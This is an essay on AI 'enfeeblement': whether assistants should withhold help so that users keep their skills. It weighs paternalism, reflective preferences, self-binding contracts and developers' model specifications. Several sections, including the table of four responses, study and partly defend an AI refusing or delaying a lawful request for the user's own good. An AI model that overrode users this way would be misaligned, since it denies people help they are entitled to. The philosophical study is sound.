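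Perfect alignment assumes that someone has solved the learning problem, so none of this refutes the reply. But an imperfect attempt would tend to err towards enfeeblement, because the plainest evidence favours handing over the work. In some cases there may also be nothing to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that people's preferences are often incomplete, because some options are good in such different ways that nobody can rank them. Their example is the choice between poverty in a democracy and material security in a country without political freedom. If Marta couldn't say, however long she reflected, whether her free hours were worth more than her independence, then neither an AI that left her dependent nor one that made her practise would have gone against her reflective preferences.

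### Whether people would agree on reflection

Russell's claim that human beings don't want to be enfeebled covers everybody. But when Wiblin suggested that people might give up school and "just throw parties", or do whatever they found most fulfilling, Russell replied that what people find fulfilling depends heavily on their culture. He mentioned that the Incas apparently dragged ropes of thorns across their tongues, and that in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Never Let Me Go*, clones who exist to provide organs accept this purpose.

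This is a serious problem for Russell's reply. If people are plastic enough to accept a life as spare parts, they can surely come to accept being looked after, and some might still accept it after careful thought. Peter, the son in Bradbury's story, complains when his father removes the machine that paints pictures for him, and says that he wants only to look and listen and smell. Christian reads this as enfeeblement, but Peter might well call it his considered opinion. Russell could answer that a child raised by such a house hasn't reflected properly, but he would then need a standard of proper reflection that doesn't dismiss a preference as unreflective just because he thinks it is wrong.

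Among adults today the disagreement is probably less dramatic. I expect nearly everyone to say they don't want to be helpless, but few to agree on which skills that requires. Much of this disagreement is harmless because each person can have a different assistant. Marta's can leave the accounts to her, and her neighbour's can leave the cooking to him. The disagreement matters more if a single AI acts for everyone. Yudkowsky's proposal covers only the wishes that cohere, and those might include "don't let us become helpless" but very little about how to prevent it.

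People can also want not to be helpless in general and yet be happy to lose each individual skill. Suppose an assistant asks Marta about twenty skills, one at a time, and each comes out at −0.25. After reflecting on each, she gives them all up and is left in a condition she would have rejected if the assistant had shown her the overall result. An AI that served her reflective preferences would have to ask her about all twenty losses together, and might find that she wanted to keep five of the skills but didn't much mind which.

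A person can disagree with herself at different ages. Russell asks whether a machine should help the human of 2022, the human of 2035 or some average of the two. At thirty, Marta would plan to keep practising if the effort counted as −2 and the benefit as 3. At fifty she is so rusty that the effort counts as −5, and the plan is worth 0.5 × (−5 + 3) = −1. At each age she has thought about it and is right about her own situation. An assistant that follows her preference at thirty keeps her competent, while one that waits for her opinion at fifty finds that she no longer wants to be competent. To protect competence, an assistant therefore has to act before the skill is gone.

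### Whether anyone would build it or buy it

Russell is fairly optimistic about the market for machines that learn what people want. Summarizing Russell's book at the start of the 80,000 Hours episode, Wiblin explained that people would pay more for an assistant that knew their preferences well enough to schedule meetings without asking. But the assistant satisfies this preference by being more helpful. Wiblin also described an AI that weighed everyone's interests equally and left for Somalia to help people who were worse off, and he asked why anyone would buy one. An assistant that leaves its owner some of the work at least serves her interests, but it might be nearly as hard to sell.

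Developers don't get much information about reflective preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method, people compare pairs of answers and a system learns to produce the kind they rate highly. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues observe that these raters judge things like how well an answer follows instructions, and that such judgments don't represent what a person wants across different situations and over long periods. A rater who compares two drafts of a letter to Marta's sister isn't asked whether Marta should have written the letter herself. Christian makes a similar point about Netflix, which has plenty of data on what people click and how long they watch, but much less on whether they were glad of it afterwards. In 2016 a movement called Time Well Spent pressed social media companies to optimise for what users would approve of in retrospect. Anthropic now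 asks its Claude models to consider whether people would, on reflection, endorse relying on them.

People sometimes want help that makes them do the work themselves. They pay piano teachers and personal trainers, and they don't think a piano teacher is unhelpful for leaving the playing to them. But they choose only one or two skills to learn this way, usually ones they enjoy or admire, and they see the teacher only at set times. Marta's assistant would have to hold back on an ordinary evening, when she wanted the letter done and a competitor's product would do it for her.

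In the worked example, her choice of assistant would depend on when she made it. If she picks one today to start next month, the assistant that keeps her practising is worth 0.5 more to her per evening than the one that doesn't, but if she can switch on the evening itself, it is worth 0.5 less. A contract that she signed in January and couldn't cancel until December would therefore keep her in practice, whereas if she could cancel at any time, she would probably switch to the other assistant by the first long Tuesday.

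## The objection that protecting competence is paternalism

Suppose Marta signs that contract in January. One evening in March she asks the assistant to write a report for work, and it tells her to do it herself. She is an adult who has made a perfectly lawful request, and a machine that could have met it in ten seconds has decided she is better off if it doesn't. Many people would call this a malfunction. Their argument is simple:

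1. A perfectly aligned AI does what the person it serves wants.
2. An AI that withholds help for the person's own good does not do what that person wants.
3. So an AI that protects people's competence by withholding help is misaligned.

If this is right, protecting people's competence is itself an alignment failure. It also gives the AI authority over how people should live, because the AI can't decide which tasks are good for Marta without some view of a good life for her.

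Some of Russell's remarks support the objection. He told 80,000 Hours that it makes no sense to want to build machines that do what you don't want. He was explaining why machines shouldn't care more about animals than people do, but the point also applies to a machine that won't write a report. After Wiblin called the shoelace example patronizing, Russell conceded that a parent was the wrong model for the machine. If anything, he said, people are the parents, and the machines would be treating them as the children. His defence is that a properly designed machine intervenes only as far as human autonomy allows. But autonomy can mean being left to choose or being able to manage on your own, and the two conflict in the example of Marta's evening.

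The second premise is true if "want" refers to Marta's immediate preferences. It is false if "want" refers to her reflective preferences and she would, on reflection, rather write the report herself. But someone still has to judge what she would prefer on reflection, and in this case the machine makes that judgment.

### What counts as paternalism

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, one person acts paternalistically towards another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy, without her consent, and only because he thinks it will do her good. It isn't obvious that an unhelpful assistant interferes with anyone's liberty. A neighbour who won't write Marta's report hasn't interfered with her. The entry gives a similar puzzle about a father who thinks one of his children is bad with money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to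 spend it in the child's interests. The child had no legal claim to the money, so it is hard to name any liberty the father took away.

How much the refusal restricts Marta depends largely on whether she can get the same help elsewhere. If she can get her report from a rival's assistant in a minute, the refusal is an annoyance. If every assistant on the market withholds that help, or a law requires them all to, the refusal works like a prohibition.

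The classic case against paternalism comes from the philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859). He held that the only good reason for exercising power over an adult against his will is to prevent harm to others, and that the adult's own good, "either physical or moral", is not enough. Mill was thinking of legal penalties and the pressure of public opinion, so a machine that declines a request is at most a marginal case of what he opposed. Later in the book he also called for much more effort to promote the good of others, so he would presumably have had no objection to an assistant that told Marta she was getting rusty and then wrote the report.

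Mill also argued in *On Liberty* that people exercise their judgment, and even their moral preferences, only when they make choices, and that these faculties, like muscles, improve only with use. He was criticizing people who follow custom, but his argument applies to people who always accept an AI assistant's recommendation too, because they get no practice at choosing either.

In *Two Concepts of Liberty*, Isaiah Berlin (1958) accused Mill of confusing the idea that interference is bad in itself with the idea that people should become independent, original and truth-loving, and that only freedom can make them so. The claim about freedom is factual, and Berlin thought the historical evidence was against it. Strict communities, such as the Calvinists of Scotland and New England, seem to have produced at least as many such people as tolerant societies. Berlin wrote that Mill would face "a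 cruel dilemma" if his two goals turned out to be incompatible.

Capable AI may make Mill's principle of non-interference incompatible with his ideal of character. Marta's abilities fade without any interference when everyone leaves her alone with a very good assistant. Readers who follow Mill on non-interference will want the assistant to write the report for her, while those who share his ideal of character will want it to hold back.

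People lack what Berlin called negative freedom only when other people prevent them from doing something they could otherwise do. He thought it would be eccentric to call a man enslaved because he can't jump more than ten feet in the air, and he would not have described Marta's loss of skill as a loss of liberty either. A developer that withholds help therefore can't claim to be protecting her negative freedom. It would have to appeal to what he called positive freedom, being one's own master, and Berlin distrusted what people had done in the name of that ideal.

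### Speaking for someone's "real" self

People who want to master themselves tend to picture a rational self that plans and a lower self that gives in to impulse. Berlin worried that once they accept this picture, a ruler can claim to speak for their rational selves and ignore what they actually say. He accepted that coercing people for the sake of something like public health is sometimes right. But he called it a "monstrous impersonation" to claim that they have really chosen it, because they would choose it if they were wiser, and that nobody has coerced them.

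Russell's reply to the enfeeblement worry is uncomfortably close to paternalism, since it counts an AI's refusal to tie your laces as something you want. Yudkowsky's proposal is closer still, because his AI could overrule every living person on the grounds that they would agree if they knew more and thought faster.

Still, Berlin's complaint was partly about honesty. In a 1962 television interview, transcribed on the Isaiah Berlin Virtual Library's *Two Concepts of Liberty* page, he accepted that people need some goods besides freedom, such as security, whether they want them or not. But he insisted that curtailing freedom "isn't the same as freedom". By this standard, a developer that overrode Marta because it thought she would otherwise be worse off could admit that, but could not claim to be doing only what she wanted.

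A claim about what someone would want on reflection is much less sinister if that person can refute it. If the assistant guesses that Marta would rather write the report herself, asks her, and drops the idea when she says no, it hasn't claimed to speak for her. It would be a problem if the assistant instead treated her refusal as further evidence of how badly she needs the practice.

A more recent criticism is that there may be no rational self to speak for. When people choose inconsistently, many behavioural economists treat some of the choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited intelligence and perfect self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) argue in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this method assumes each person has an inner rational agent whose wishes are distorted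 by a faulty psychological shell.

In their main thought experiment, a man named Joe chooses between cake and fruit in a cafeteria and takes whichever is displayed more prominently. Suppose we give Joe a perfect memory, Einstein's intelligence and Gandhi's willpower. He now knows exactly how much good the fruit would do him and how much he would enjoy the cake. But he may still be unable to say which is worth more overall. In that case he makes no error by taking the one in front, and he has no hidden preference for the cafeteria director to discover.

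In one experiment they discuss, from 1998, Read and van Leeuwen offered workers free snacks for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, picked unhealthy snacks more often than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. So even people's plans for next week depend on how they feel when they make them. The worked example of Marta's contract assumed that she sees her future evenings clearly when she plans in advance. But if she would plan differently on a restful Sunday than after a bad Tuesday, it isn't clear why the Sunday plan should override the Tuesday one.

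Infante and colleagues accept, as an exception to their criticism, that a model with one far-sighted system and one impulsive system may reasonably describe a drug user who repeatedly tries to quit and fails. Someone who keeps signing up to practise and keeps giving in is a mild version of this, and an assistant can see the conflict in her behaviour without assuming anything hidden. In *On the Econ within*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman (2016), one of the people they criticise, questions their claims that purified preferences have no psychological basis and that there is little evidence about them. Even if he is right, an assistant would need evidence about each user's purified preferences for each skill.

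### Whether the choice was voluntary

Mill imagined a man about to cross a damaged bridge. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, he speaks only Japanese, so nobody can warn him. A soft paternalist would let a bystander hold him back, but only to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, the bystander must let him go. A hard paternalist thinks that even then it may sometimes be right to keep holding him.

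The philosopher Joel Feinberg defended the soft position. Arneson (1980) quotes him in *Mill versus Paternalism* as saying that the state may stop people from harming themselves only when their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, while the state finds out whether it is. Feinberg was writing about states, but his test is easy to apply to an assistant. If Marta doesn't realise that delegating every report will make her lose the ability to write one, the assistant may stop and tell her, but if she already knows, it should write the report.

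The case is harder when she knows perfectly well what she is choosing and is tired. A soft paternalist can tell her that she is putting tonight's comfort ahead of her own plans, but if she then chooses voluntarily, he has to respect it. Tiredness doesn't make her choice involuntary, though it would help defenders of withholding if it did. People sign leases, accept jobs and end relationships when they are tired, and if none of those choices were voluntary, soft paternalism would permit almost as much interference as hard paternalism.

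Some philosophers would permit the interference anyway. Arneson later argued, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, that even Feinberg's case against hard paternalism, the best available, fails. Gerald Dworkin, on Arneson's summary, thinks restrictions on liberty may be right when they make a person better able to lead a rationally ordered life. That might justify protecting Marta's ability to weigh a hard decision, but hardly her bookkeeping skills. On these views, an assistant could be paternalistic and still do the right thing. It would be aligned under Gabriel's definitions based on her interests or on what it morally ought to do, but perhaps not under his others.

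### Four answers to one request

At nine in the evening, Marta types "write this report for me". A developer that wants to protect her competence could design the assistant to respond in any of these ways:

| What the assistant does | What happens to her wish |
|---|---|
| Refuses | Overrides it |
| Starts teaching her, but writes the report if she asks again | Delays it and informs it |
| Asks once whether she wants the report written or wants help writing it, then does as she says | Informs it |
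| Refuses because she asked it to in January | Honours January's wish and overrides tonight's |

If the assistant refuses outright, it overrides the only wish Marta has expressed. It also assumes it knows what is at stake, when the report might be due in an hour and a colleague's job might depend on it. A soft paternalist could defend refusing only if Marta might be uninformed or in no state to choose, and only until the assistant had found out whether she was.

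Teaching by default is what Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler call a nudge, a way of presenting options that predictably changes what people choose without forbidding anything or significantly changing the incentives. Staff save more, for example, when their employer enrols them in a pension plan automatically and lets them leave easily. Some people would likewise accept a lesson when they would otherwise have taken the finished report. But in the worked example, practising on the evening itself came out 0.5 units worse than delegating, so the lesson changes what Marta does only if having to ask twice bothers her by more than 0.5 units. If the extra step is too small to bother anyone, it will protect only the people who accept whatever appears first, and they have hardly chosen to be competent.

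Asking Marta once doesn't override her choices, and she may learn something from the question that she hadn't considered. But her answer may depend on when she is asked. The snack experiment suggests that she might answer differently at nine in the evening than after lunch, and an answer she gave at thirty may not suit her at fifty. A developer could fix some of this by asking her again every year or so, at a time of day when she isn't busy.

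Self-binding is a person's advance request to be held to a plan against later temptation. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his sailors tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them, and he tells the sailors to ignore him if he begs to be let go. The pension scheme Save More Tomorrow is a gentler version, in which employees agree in advance to save part of their future pay rises, because people find it easier to give up money they haven't yet received. When Marta asks the assistant for her report in March, her request conflicts with her own earlier wish, which the assistant honours by refusing.

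### Consent, defaults and the right to change one's mind

Self-binding answers much of the objection. Interference is paternalistic only without consent, and Marta consented. The assistant's authority over her evening comes from her, not from a claim to know better, much as an alarm clock wakes its owner because he set it. Berlin's warning is about choices people would have made if they had been wiser, but Marta actually made this request. This defence would not cover an assistant that bound people who hadn't asked, on the grounds that most people would agree if they understood their own weaknesses.

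Defenders of withholding also argue that an AI shapes people's lives even when it complies instantly. Sunstein and Thaler say a cafeteria director has to put something at the front of the counter, so she can't avoid influencing what people eat and may as well steer them towards what is good for them. Similarly, a company that makes instant, finished reports the default affects how millions of people spend their evenings, whether it means to or not.

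This is a reasonable point about influence, but it doesn't show that the company should steer people towards competence. As Infante and colleagues note, Sunstein and Thaler's director needs a basis for steering her customers, and she has none if their underlying preferences also depend on how the food is arranged. The cases also differ because the customers hadn't asked for anything when the director laid out the counter, whereas Marta has asked for a report. The company has to decide which buttons she sees and whether the assistant mentions that it could teach her, but it can easily give her the report she asked for.

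Scale also matters. When a friend tells Marta to write the report herself, the friend knows her, has nothing to sell and will listen if she argues. A company that sets a default for a billion people knows very little about most of them. A default that changes what only 2% of them do affects twenty million people, and if the company is wrong about what is good for them, its mistake affects them all at once. Mill called for disinterested effort to promote other people's good, and a company that sells either lessons or finished reports isn't disinterested.

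Berlin distinguished between how much others interfere with a person and who governs her, and pointed out that a liberal-minded despot could interfere very little. A mild default from a single company hardly interferes with Marta, but it still leaves the company in charge of something she might prefer to decide herself. Letting users choose their own default would help, though judging by the pension schemes, many would probably never change it.

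A person must be able to revoke a self-binding commitment. Marta's circumstances may change, or she may decide that January was a mistake. But if she can cancel at any moment, she will cancel on the first long Tuesday and the commitment will have done nothing. One compromise is to let her cancel whenever she likes, with effect from the next day. In the worked example, escaping tonight's practice is worth 0.5 to her, so she would cancel if it took effect at once. With a day's notice, she can cancel only later evenings. If practice still benefits her by 3, each of those evenings is worth +0.5 and she keeps the commitment. If she has really changed her mind and now puts the benefit at 1.5, each is worth −0.25 and she cancels.

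The contract can then take up at most one evening she would rather have had free. The delay separates temptation from a change of mind, at least if her mood tonight doesn't affect how she sees next week. The snack experiment suggests it might, so the assistant could also ask her to confirm the cancellation after lunch. The contract would also need an exception for emergencies.

### When someone knowingly chooses dependence

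None of this helps with a person who has no conflict to resolve. Suppose Marta's neighbour has read everything written about enfeeblement. He has thought about it for a year, on good days and bad ones, and has tried living without an assistant for a month. He then tells his assistant to take over everything it can and never raise the subject again.

A soft paternalist has to let someone depend on AI if he understands the risk and still wants to. An assistant that serves his reflective preferences has to go along with it too, because he endorses the dependence. Anyone who still wants to stop him needs a different kind of reason. One possibility is that his choice harms other people. Mill would accept that as grounds for interfering, but it would no longer be paternalism.

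Another argument comes from Mill's exception for slavery. He thought the law should not let people sell themselves into slavery, because doing so ends the freedom they use to make the contract. The neighbour's arrangement is different, since he can tell the assistant to stop any day. But in twenty years he may no longer have the judgment to see why he would want to, and he has told the assistant never to raise the subject, which removes the most likely prompt to reconsider. A defender of withholding could ask him to keep that prompt, perhaps by letting the assistant ask every few years whether he wants to stop. If he refuses even this, the two sides disagree about whether an adult may give up the ability to reconsider.

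If he agrees, and at seventy is still content and thinks he chose well, the remaining complaint is that his life is worse than he believes. A hard paternalist can make that complaint, and anyone defending the man's choice has to argue in reply that he has lost nothing that matters.

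## The view that lost competence is harmless if AI keeps providing

The neighbour who handed everything to his assistant has a simple defence. He learned to cook so that he could eat, and to keep accounts so that he wouldn't run out of money. Now he eats well, his money is in order, and a perfectly aligned AI will keep things that way for ever. He no longer needs those skills, so losing them does him no harm, and he has gained several hours a day for things he enjoys.

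People already accept this defence about nearly everything they use, which makes it stronger than it may sound. Marta has never been able to remove an appendix, restart a power station or grow enough food to last a winter, though most of her ancestors could grow the food. People have depended on skills they lack for generations without disaster, and they now live longer and have more interesting things to do. Nobody thinks a patient's life goes worse because she can't operate on herself. The neighbour thinks AI extends the same arrangement to everything else.

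Wiblin came close to this view when he interviewed Russell for 80,000 Hours in 2020. He described Russell's aim as keeping humans sharp and informed enough to guide their machines, perhaps forever, and said he was a little sceptical. He expected people to hand over almost everything to AI within a couple of generations because the practical benefits would be so large. As the machines proved themselves, people would have less and less to add and would eventually stop supervising them. Everyone would then "just have to hope" that the machines had learned to be good agents on people's behalf. If AI is perfectly aligned, that hope is fulfilled, and it is harder to say what would be wrong with the future Wiblin described.

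### Surgeons, farmers and the missing expert

The comparison with surgeons is flawed because specialisation can increase a community's total skills, while handing work to AI does not. In a hypothetical village, a hundred people all have the same twenty skills, such as ploughing, baking and mending clothes. If they specialise until each has only two skills, and no two people share one, each person has a tenth as many skills as before, but the village has two hundred instead of twenty. If they hand everything to AI instead, each person also loses competence, but nobody becomes better at anything, and the village may keep only the skills people practise as hobbies.

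A patient can't judge her surgeon's work, but other surgeons can, and she benefits from their judgment. People's relaxed attitude towards surgeons is therefore evidence that ignorance is harmless when other people have the knowledge, but we can infer little from it about a world in which no human does. A baker and a farmer also need each other, whereas the AI needs nothing from the people who depend on it.

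The neighbour can accept all of this and reply that it matters only if something goes wrong, which the guarantee of permanent alignment and provision rules out. That is a fair reply, but the argument then depends entirely on the guarantee, and the surgeon is only an illustration. We have no such guarantee about real surgeons, which is one reason to have more than one.

Without a guarantee that AI will keep providing, a society could still protect itself fairly cheaply by paying a few thousand people to stay in practice at running power stations and growing food, much as it pays for a fire brigade. Marta could still let her bookkeeping skills lapse. The reserve would work less well for judgment about how to live or what sort of society to have, because people can't leave those decisions to experts without giving up their own role in making them, which is what they wanted to protect.

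### What people would do all day

Even if AI reliably provides for people, they still have to fill their time. *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren*, a 1930 essay by the economist Keynes, predicted that the struggle for subsistence would be over or nearly over within a century, barring major wars or much population growth. Keynes partly supports the neighbour's view. He mocked the "purposive" man, who cares more about the remote results of his actions than about the actions themselves. Such a man, Keynes wrote, doesn't love his cat but his cat's kittens, and not really the kittens but the kittens' kittens. Keynes hoped that people freed from want would learn to prefer the good to the useful.

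But Keynes also dreaded the change. He thought nature had shaped human beings to solve the economic problem, so solving it would deprive them of their traditional purpose, and he suggested that a general "nervous breakdown" might follow. He thought most rich people of his day had failed at leisure, though there is now better evidence on this than his impressions. He expected people to need some work for ages to come and proposed sharing it out in fifteen-hour weeks. He wrote that the peoples who would enjoy abundance were those who kept alive "the art of life itself". Keynes therefore treated living well without having to work as a competence that people can lack.

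His forecast about working hours has not come true so far. In the podcast interview *The path to utopia* (Clearer Thinking, 2024), Bostrom estimated that people work perhaps 25% less than they did then and have taken most of their extra productivity as consumption. Much of that consumption is an attempt to outdo other people, which growth can't satisfy for everyone. Two billionaires who each want the world's biggest yacht can't both have it, however much the economy grows. But this history doesn't show that people would keep working alongside very capable AI. If AI does every job better and more cheaply, nobody will pay people to work, so wanting a bigger yacht will give them no reason to do it.

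The fullest case for welcoming such a world is *Automation and Utopia* (2019) by John Danaher, who writes on the philosophy of technology. In his summary of the book, *Automation and Utopia is now available*, he argues that work is bad for most people most of the time and that humans should hurry to make themselves obsolete at it. He is much less happy about automating the rest of life, which he thinks undermines achievement, distracts and manipulates people, and makes the world harder to understand. He would presumably approve of Marta leaving her job but worry about an assistant that makes her personal decisions.

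Danaher considers two remedies. People could merge with machines to keep up with them, or retreat into virtual worlds and devote themselves to games and other pursuits. He prefers the virtual worlds. According to the Dublin Review of Books, he rejects merging partly because it would make people too dependent on technology. Virtual worlds depend on technology too, so this is a strange reason to prefer them. It makes more sense if what matters is who performs the activity, since a chess player who relies on a server still chooses her own moves.

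Games already had this role in *The Grasshopper* (1978), in which the philosopher Bernard Suits defended the insect in Aesop's fable that played all summer while the ant worked. *Games and the Good*, by Hurka and Tasioulas, examines why games are valuable, and Hurka's half sets out Suits's definition. A game has a goal that can be described without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. Its rules forbid the easiest way of reaching that goal, such as carrying the ball there by hand. The players accept the rules because the rules make the game possible. A farmer who harvests by hand because he can't afford a machine isn't playing a game, since he would rather have the machine.

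In Suits's utopia, where everything useful is available on demand, people mainly play games. One character takes up carpentry to build houses he could have ordered by telepathy, because carpentry needs more skill. Marta could likewise do her accounts on paper as a hobby. Erspamer and Ridge point out that Suits contradicts himself. He says games need inefficiency but defines inefficiency in a way that rules it out in utopia, so his utopia could contain no games. The problem looks fixable, because hitting a ball into a distant hole is harder than carrying it there, even for someone with unlimited time and golf balls.

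In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) imagines a "post-instrumental" condition in which human effort has no practical use. On Clearer Thinking, he compared everyday necessities, such as paying rent and brushing teeth, to the exoskeleton that holds an insect's soft parts together. Without them, people might turn into contented blobs. He then described an alternative in which people have enormous pleasure and beautiful and true things to enjoy. They could also set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do, and they would still have some real purposes that come from other people. For example, if Marta cares what her sister wants, and her sister wants a letter Marta wrote herself, an assistant can't write it for her.

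The letter is a good example of how a skill can stay useful even when AI can do everything, but it stays useful only while people still want such things from each other. Bostrom himself suggested that AI companions might become better company than friends, and that a generation brought up with them might regard the preference for real people as a hang-up.

In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". "Deep redundancy" extends to things people do to improve themselves, because tiny robots could exercise their bodies overnight and AI could edit new skills into their brains. If that worked, Marta could wake up an excellent accountant and still have no reason to do any accounting. She would no longer be enfeebled, but anyone who thinks a good life involves doing difficult and useful things would have nearly the same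 complaint as before.

### Whether doing things yourself is good in itself

That complaint rests on the idea that comfort and contentment aren't enough, and Russell seems to agree. When Wiblin suggested to him on 80,000 Hours that designers could make conscious machines extremely happy whenever they satisfied human preferences, Russell objected that nobody would want a human being to be drugged into being a happy servant with no freedom. Marta is the one being served, but in both cases something is missing despite the contentment.

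The most famous argument for this is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which stimulates the brain to give a person the pleasure of any activity she chooses. She may believe she is climbing Everest or discovering a cure for cancer, but she isn't doing either. Many people think a life on the machine would be missing something even if it felt wonderful. Hurka concludes that people value being connected to reality, both through knowledge and through achieving their goals in the world.

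Marta's life differs from life on the machine because her assistant really files her tax returns and she has no false beliefs about who did the work. So the thought experiment counts against her life only to the extent that something is missing when another agent achieves her goals for her.

Hurka's account of achievement implies that something is lost even if AI keeps providing. He argues that an achievement must be difficult as well as successful, so tying a shoelace is an achievement only for someone whose disability makes it hard. Much of the difficulty comes from having to fit many steps together. He illustrates this with a simple scoring system, in which each goal a person achieves counts 1, plus 1 for every other goal she achieved as a means to it.

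Suppose Marta organises a family reunion. She has to get everybody there and feed them, and each of these jobs involves two smaller ones. The reunion has six goals below it and scores 7, the two main jobs score 3 each, and the four small ones score 1 each:

$$7 + (2 \times 3) + (4 \times 1) = 17$$

Seven unrelated goals would score only 7. If Marta just tells the assistant to organise a reunion, she has achieved at most one goal, and it wasn't difficult.

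But the assistant also lets her attempt things she could never have managed alone. She could direct a film while AI handles the cameras and sets, and it would take a lot of skill to keep track of so many connected steps. Her total might then be far higher than 17, if the steps that AI carried out count as hers. People credit film directors for scenes that somebody else shot, but they don't credit a diner for the meal she ordered. Marta would have to be more like the director, but the easier the assistant is to use, the more she can just order what she wants, like the diner.

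The remark about shoelaces creates a problem for anyone who uses achievement to argue against enfeeblement. If a task can become an achievement because someone finds it hard, then people who lose their skills gain new opportunities to achieve things. Writing a letter, which Marta did without thinking at thirty, might be an achievement for her at fifty. This is even clearer on the philosopher Gwen Bradford's account, which measures difficulty by how intense an effort is and how long it lasts. People with few skills could put in as much effort as anyone else, provided they weren't idle. But Hurka's scoring system rewards complicated projects, so people who can manage only simple ones will score badly.

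In his half of the paper, Tasioulas argues that the main good in games is play, not achievement. If he is right, someone who plays tennis badly and loves it may be missing very little. *Games and the Good Life* argues that both accounts are insightful but neither is exactly right. None of these views gives much reason to think that Marta in particular needs to be good at bookkeeping.

### Losing the capacity to care

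In his book *Human Compatible*, Russell worried that humans would become "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines". Rousse thinks this misses the deepest danger, which is that people could lose the capacity to care. He means the ability to find that things matter and to get involved with them, which he divides into four skills.

Receptivity is being open to things one hadn't planned to care about. For example, people fall in love before they have worked out whether it is a good idea, and a dating app that presents a ready-made list of matches leaves less room for this.

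Articulation means putting a vague concern into words that others can share. The phrase "sexual harassment", for instance, helped women recognise mistreatment at work and organise against it.

Commitment under uncertainty is staking oneself on a person or a project without any guarantee. Part of the uncertainty is about oneself, since Marta couldn't have known before she had a son how it would change her. Rousse includes the ability to revise a commitment or let it go as part of this, and Marta would practise that ability less if her assistant held her rigidly to what she once said she wanted.

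Coordination is the skill of making requests and promises, holding each other to them, and putting things right when someone fails. If two AI assistants arrange and rearrange every dinner between Marta and a friend, neither woman ever has to apologise for cancelling.

Rousse argues that people have to keep practising these skills, because caring about something always leaves more to do. If he is right, the neighbour's defence is weak even on its own terms. The neighbour gave up his skills to have more time for what he enjoys, but that time is not worth much if nothing matters to him.

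There are reasons to doubt this. Small children care intensely about nearly everything, though they can do almost nothing for themselves. The neighbour may also use his free hours to see more of his friends, which would give him more practice at coordination than his job did. And people can care about bad things. Rousse calls caring morally neutral and notes that drug cartels care about their operations just as much as Médecins Sans Frontières does.

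### Whether such a loss would threaten humanity

Much of the disagreement with the neighbour is about facts. He is wrong if the AI stops providing, if people without necessary work become miserable, or if their capacity to care withers. Evidence could in principle settle each of these questions, although people who have lost their competence may struggle to check whether their AI is still reliable.

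Suppose the facts turn out in his favour, so that the AI never fails and people are happy, love their friends and play difficult games. Some people would still object that nobody in this world does anything that needs doing, or that humans no longer run their own civilization. They disagree with him about what makes a life good, which no experiment can settle.

A loss of this kind counts as an existential catastrophe only if it permanently destroys most of the good that humanity could have had. To see what that would take, suppose that with aligned AI, the enjoyment, health and friendship in a typical life are worth 12 units. Achievement and self-reliance would add another *A* units if people stayed competent, and enfeeblement destroys three-quarters of those. People then lose more than half of what they could have had only if

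$$12 + \frac{A}{4} < \frac{12 + A}{2}$$

which means that *A* must be greater than 24. Achievement and self-reliance would have to be worth more than twice as much as everything else put together. Hurka gives no sign of believing anything so strong. He rejects Suits's claim that playing games is the supreme good and says that many other states and activities have comparable value.

Not everyone accepts the sum's assumption that one good can make up for another. Someone might hold that happiness counts for very little among people who can't govern themselves, in which case losing self-government would also destroy most of the 12 units. Hammerton criticises Bostrom for suggesting that rich experiences might compensate for a loss of meaning without explaining how to weigh the two, and whether enfeeblement is a "threat" depends on that weighing. The word is right for people who think self-government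 is a condition of a good life, but those who think competence is one good among several would find "threat to humanity" an exaggeration, even though a happy but enfeebled world would be worse than it could have been. Russell put a human race without purpose alongside nuclear war, but a nuclear war would take away the 12 units as well.

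## What AI developers' specifications say about dependence

At present, the companies that build AI systems mostly decide in advance how those systems should respond to users. A few publish a model specification, a document describing how they want their models to behave, which they use to train and test the models. In 2025, for instance, OpenAI announced that it had begun collecting difficult prompts to check how well its models followed each of its principles. A specification is therefore good evidence of what a company intends but weak evidence of how its models behave.

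The most detailed specifications are the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 and OpenAI's Model Spec, which OpenAI last revised on 29 October 2026. Google's guidelines for its Gemini app are much shorter and deal mainly with harmful content.

### Reliance that people would endorse

In Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, being helpful to a user involves weighing five things:

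1. Immediate desires: what the person is asking for, taken neither too literally nor too liberally.
2. Final goals: the purpose behind the request.
3. Background desiderata: standards the answer should meet even if nobody mentions them.
4. Autonomy: the person's right to make decisions about their own life.
5. Wellbeing: how the person's life goes in the long run, as well as their immediate interests.

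For Marta's report, the first four considerations favour writing it. She wants a report that will satisfy her boss and sound like her, and how she spends her evening is up to her. Only the fifth, her wellbeing, might count against it, if she would be better off in the long run staying able to write reports herself. Anthropic doesn't assign weights to the five considerations and leaves Claude to judge how to balance them.

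Anthropic is more specific about dependence. It says Claude should not encourage people to rely on it too much if this isn't in their genuine interest, and that acceptable forms of reliance are those a person "would endorse on reflection". This test is more or less Russell's reply about reflective preferences. But Anthropic's main example favours Claude doing the work, since someone who asks for a piece of code might not want to learn how to write it. This changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if Claude can reasonably infer that depending on it isn't in their interest.

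How Claude responds then depends a lot on what people happen to mention. Marta is unlikely to bring up her plan to practise on an evening when she wants to skip it. Unless Claude remembers what she said in January, it has little reason to treat her differently from someone who never cared about writing.

Anthropic also warns against helping too little. It wants Claude to treat people as intelligent adults who can work out what is good for them, and it says that being unhelpful is never automatically safe. It favors judgment over rules partly because it thinks training a model on one narrow habit can change its character more broadly. If Anthropic taught Claude to recommend professional help whenever people talked about their feelings, even when this didn't help them, Claude might come to care more about protecting itself than about the person. A rule that Claude must always teach people to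 write their own code could presumably have the same effect.

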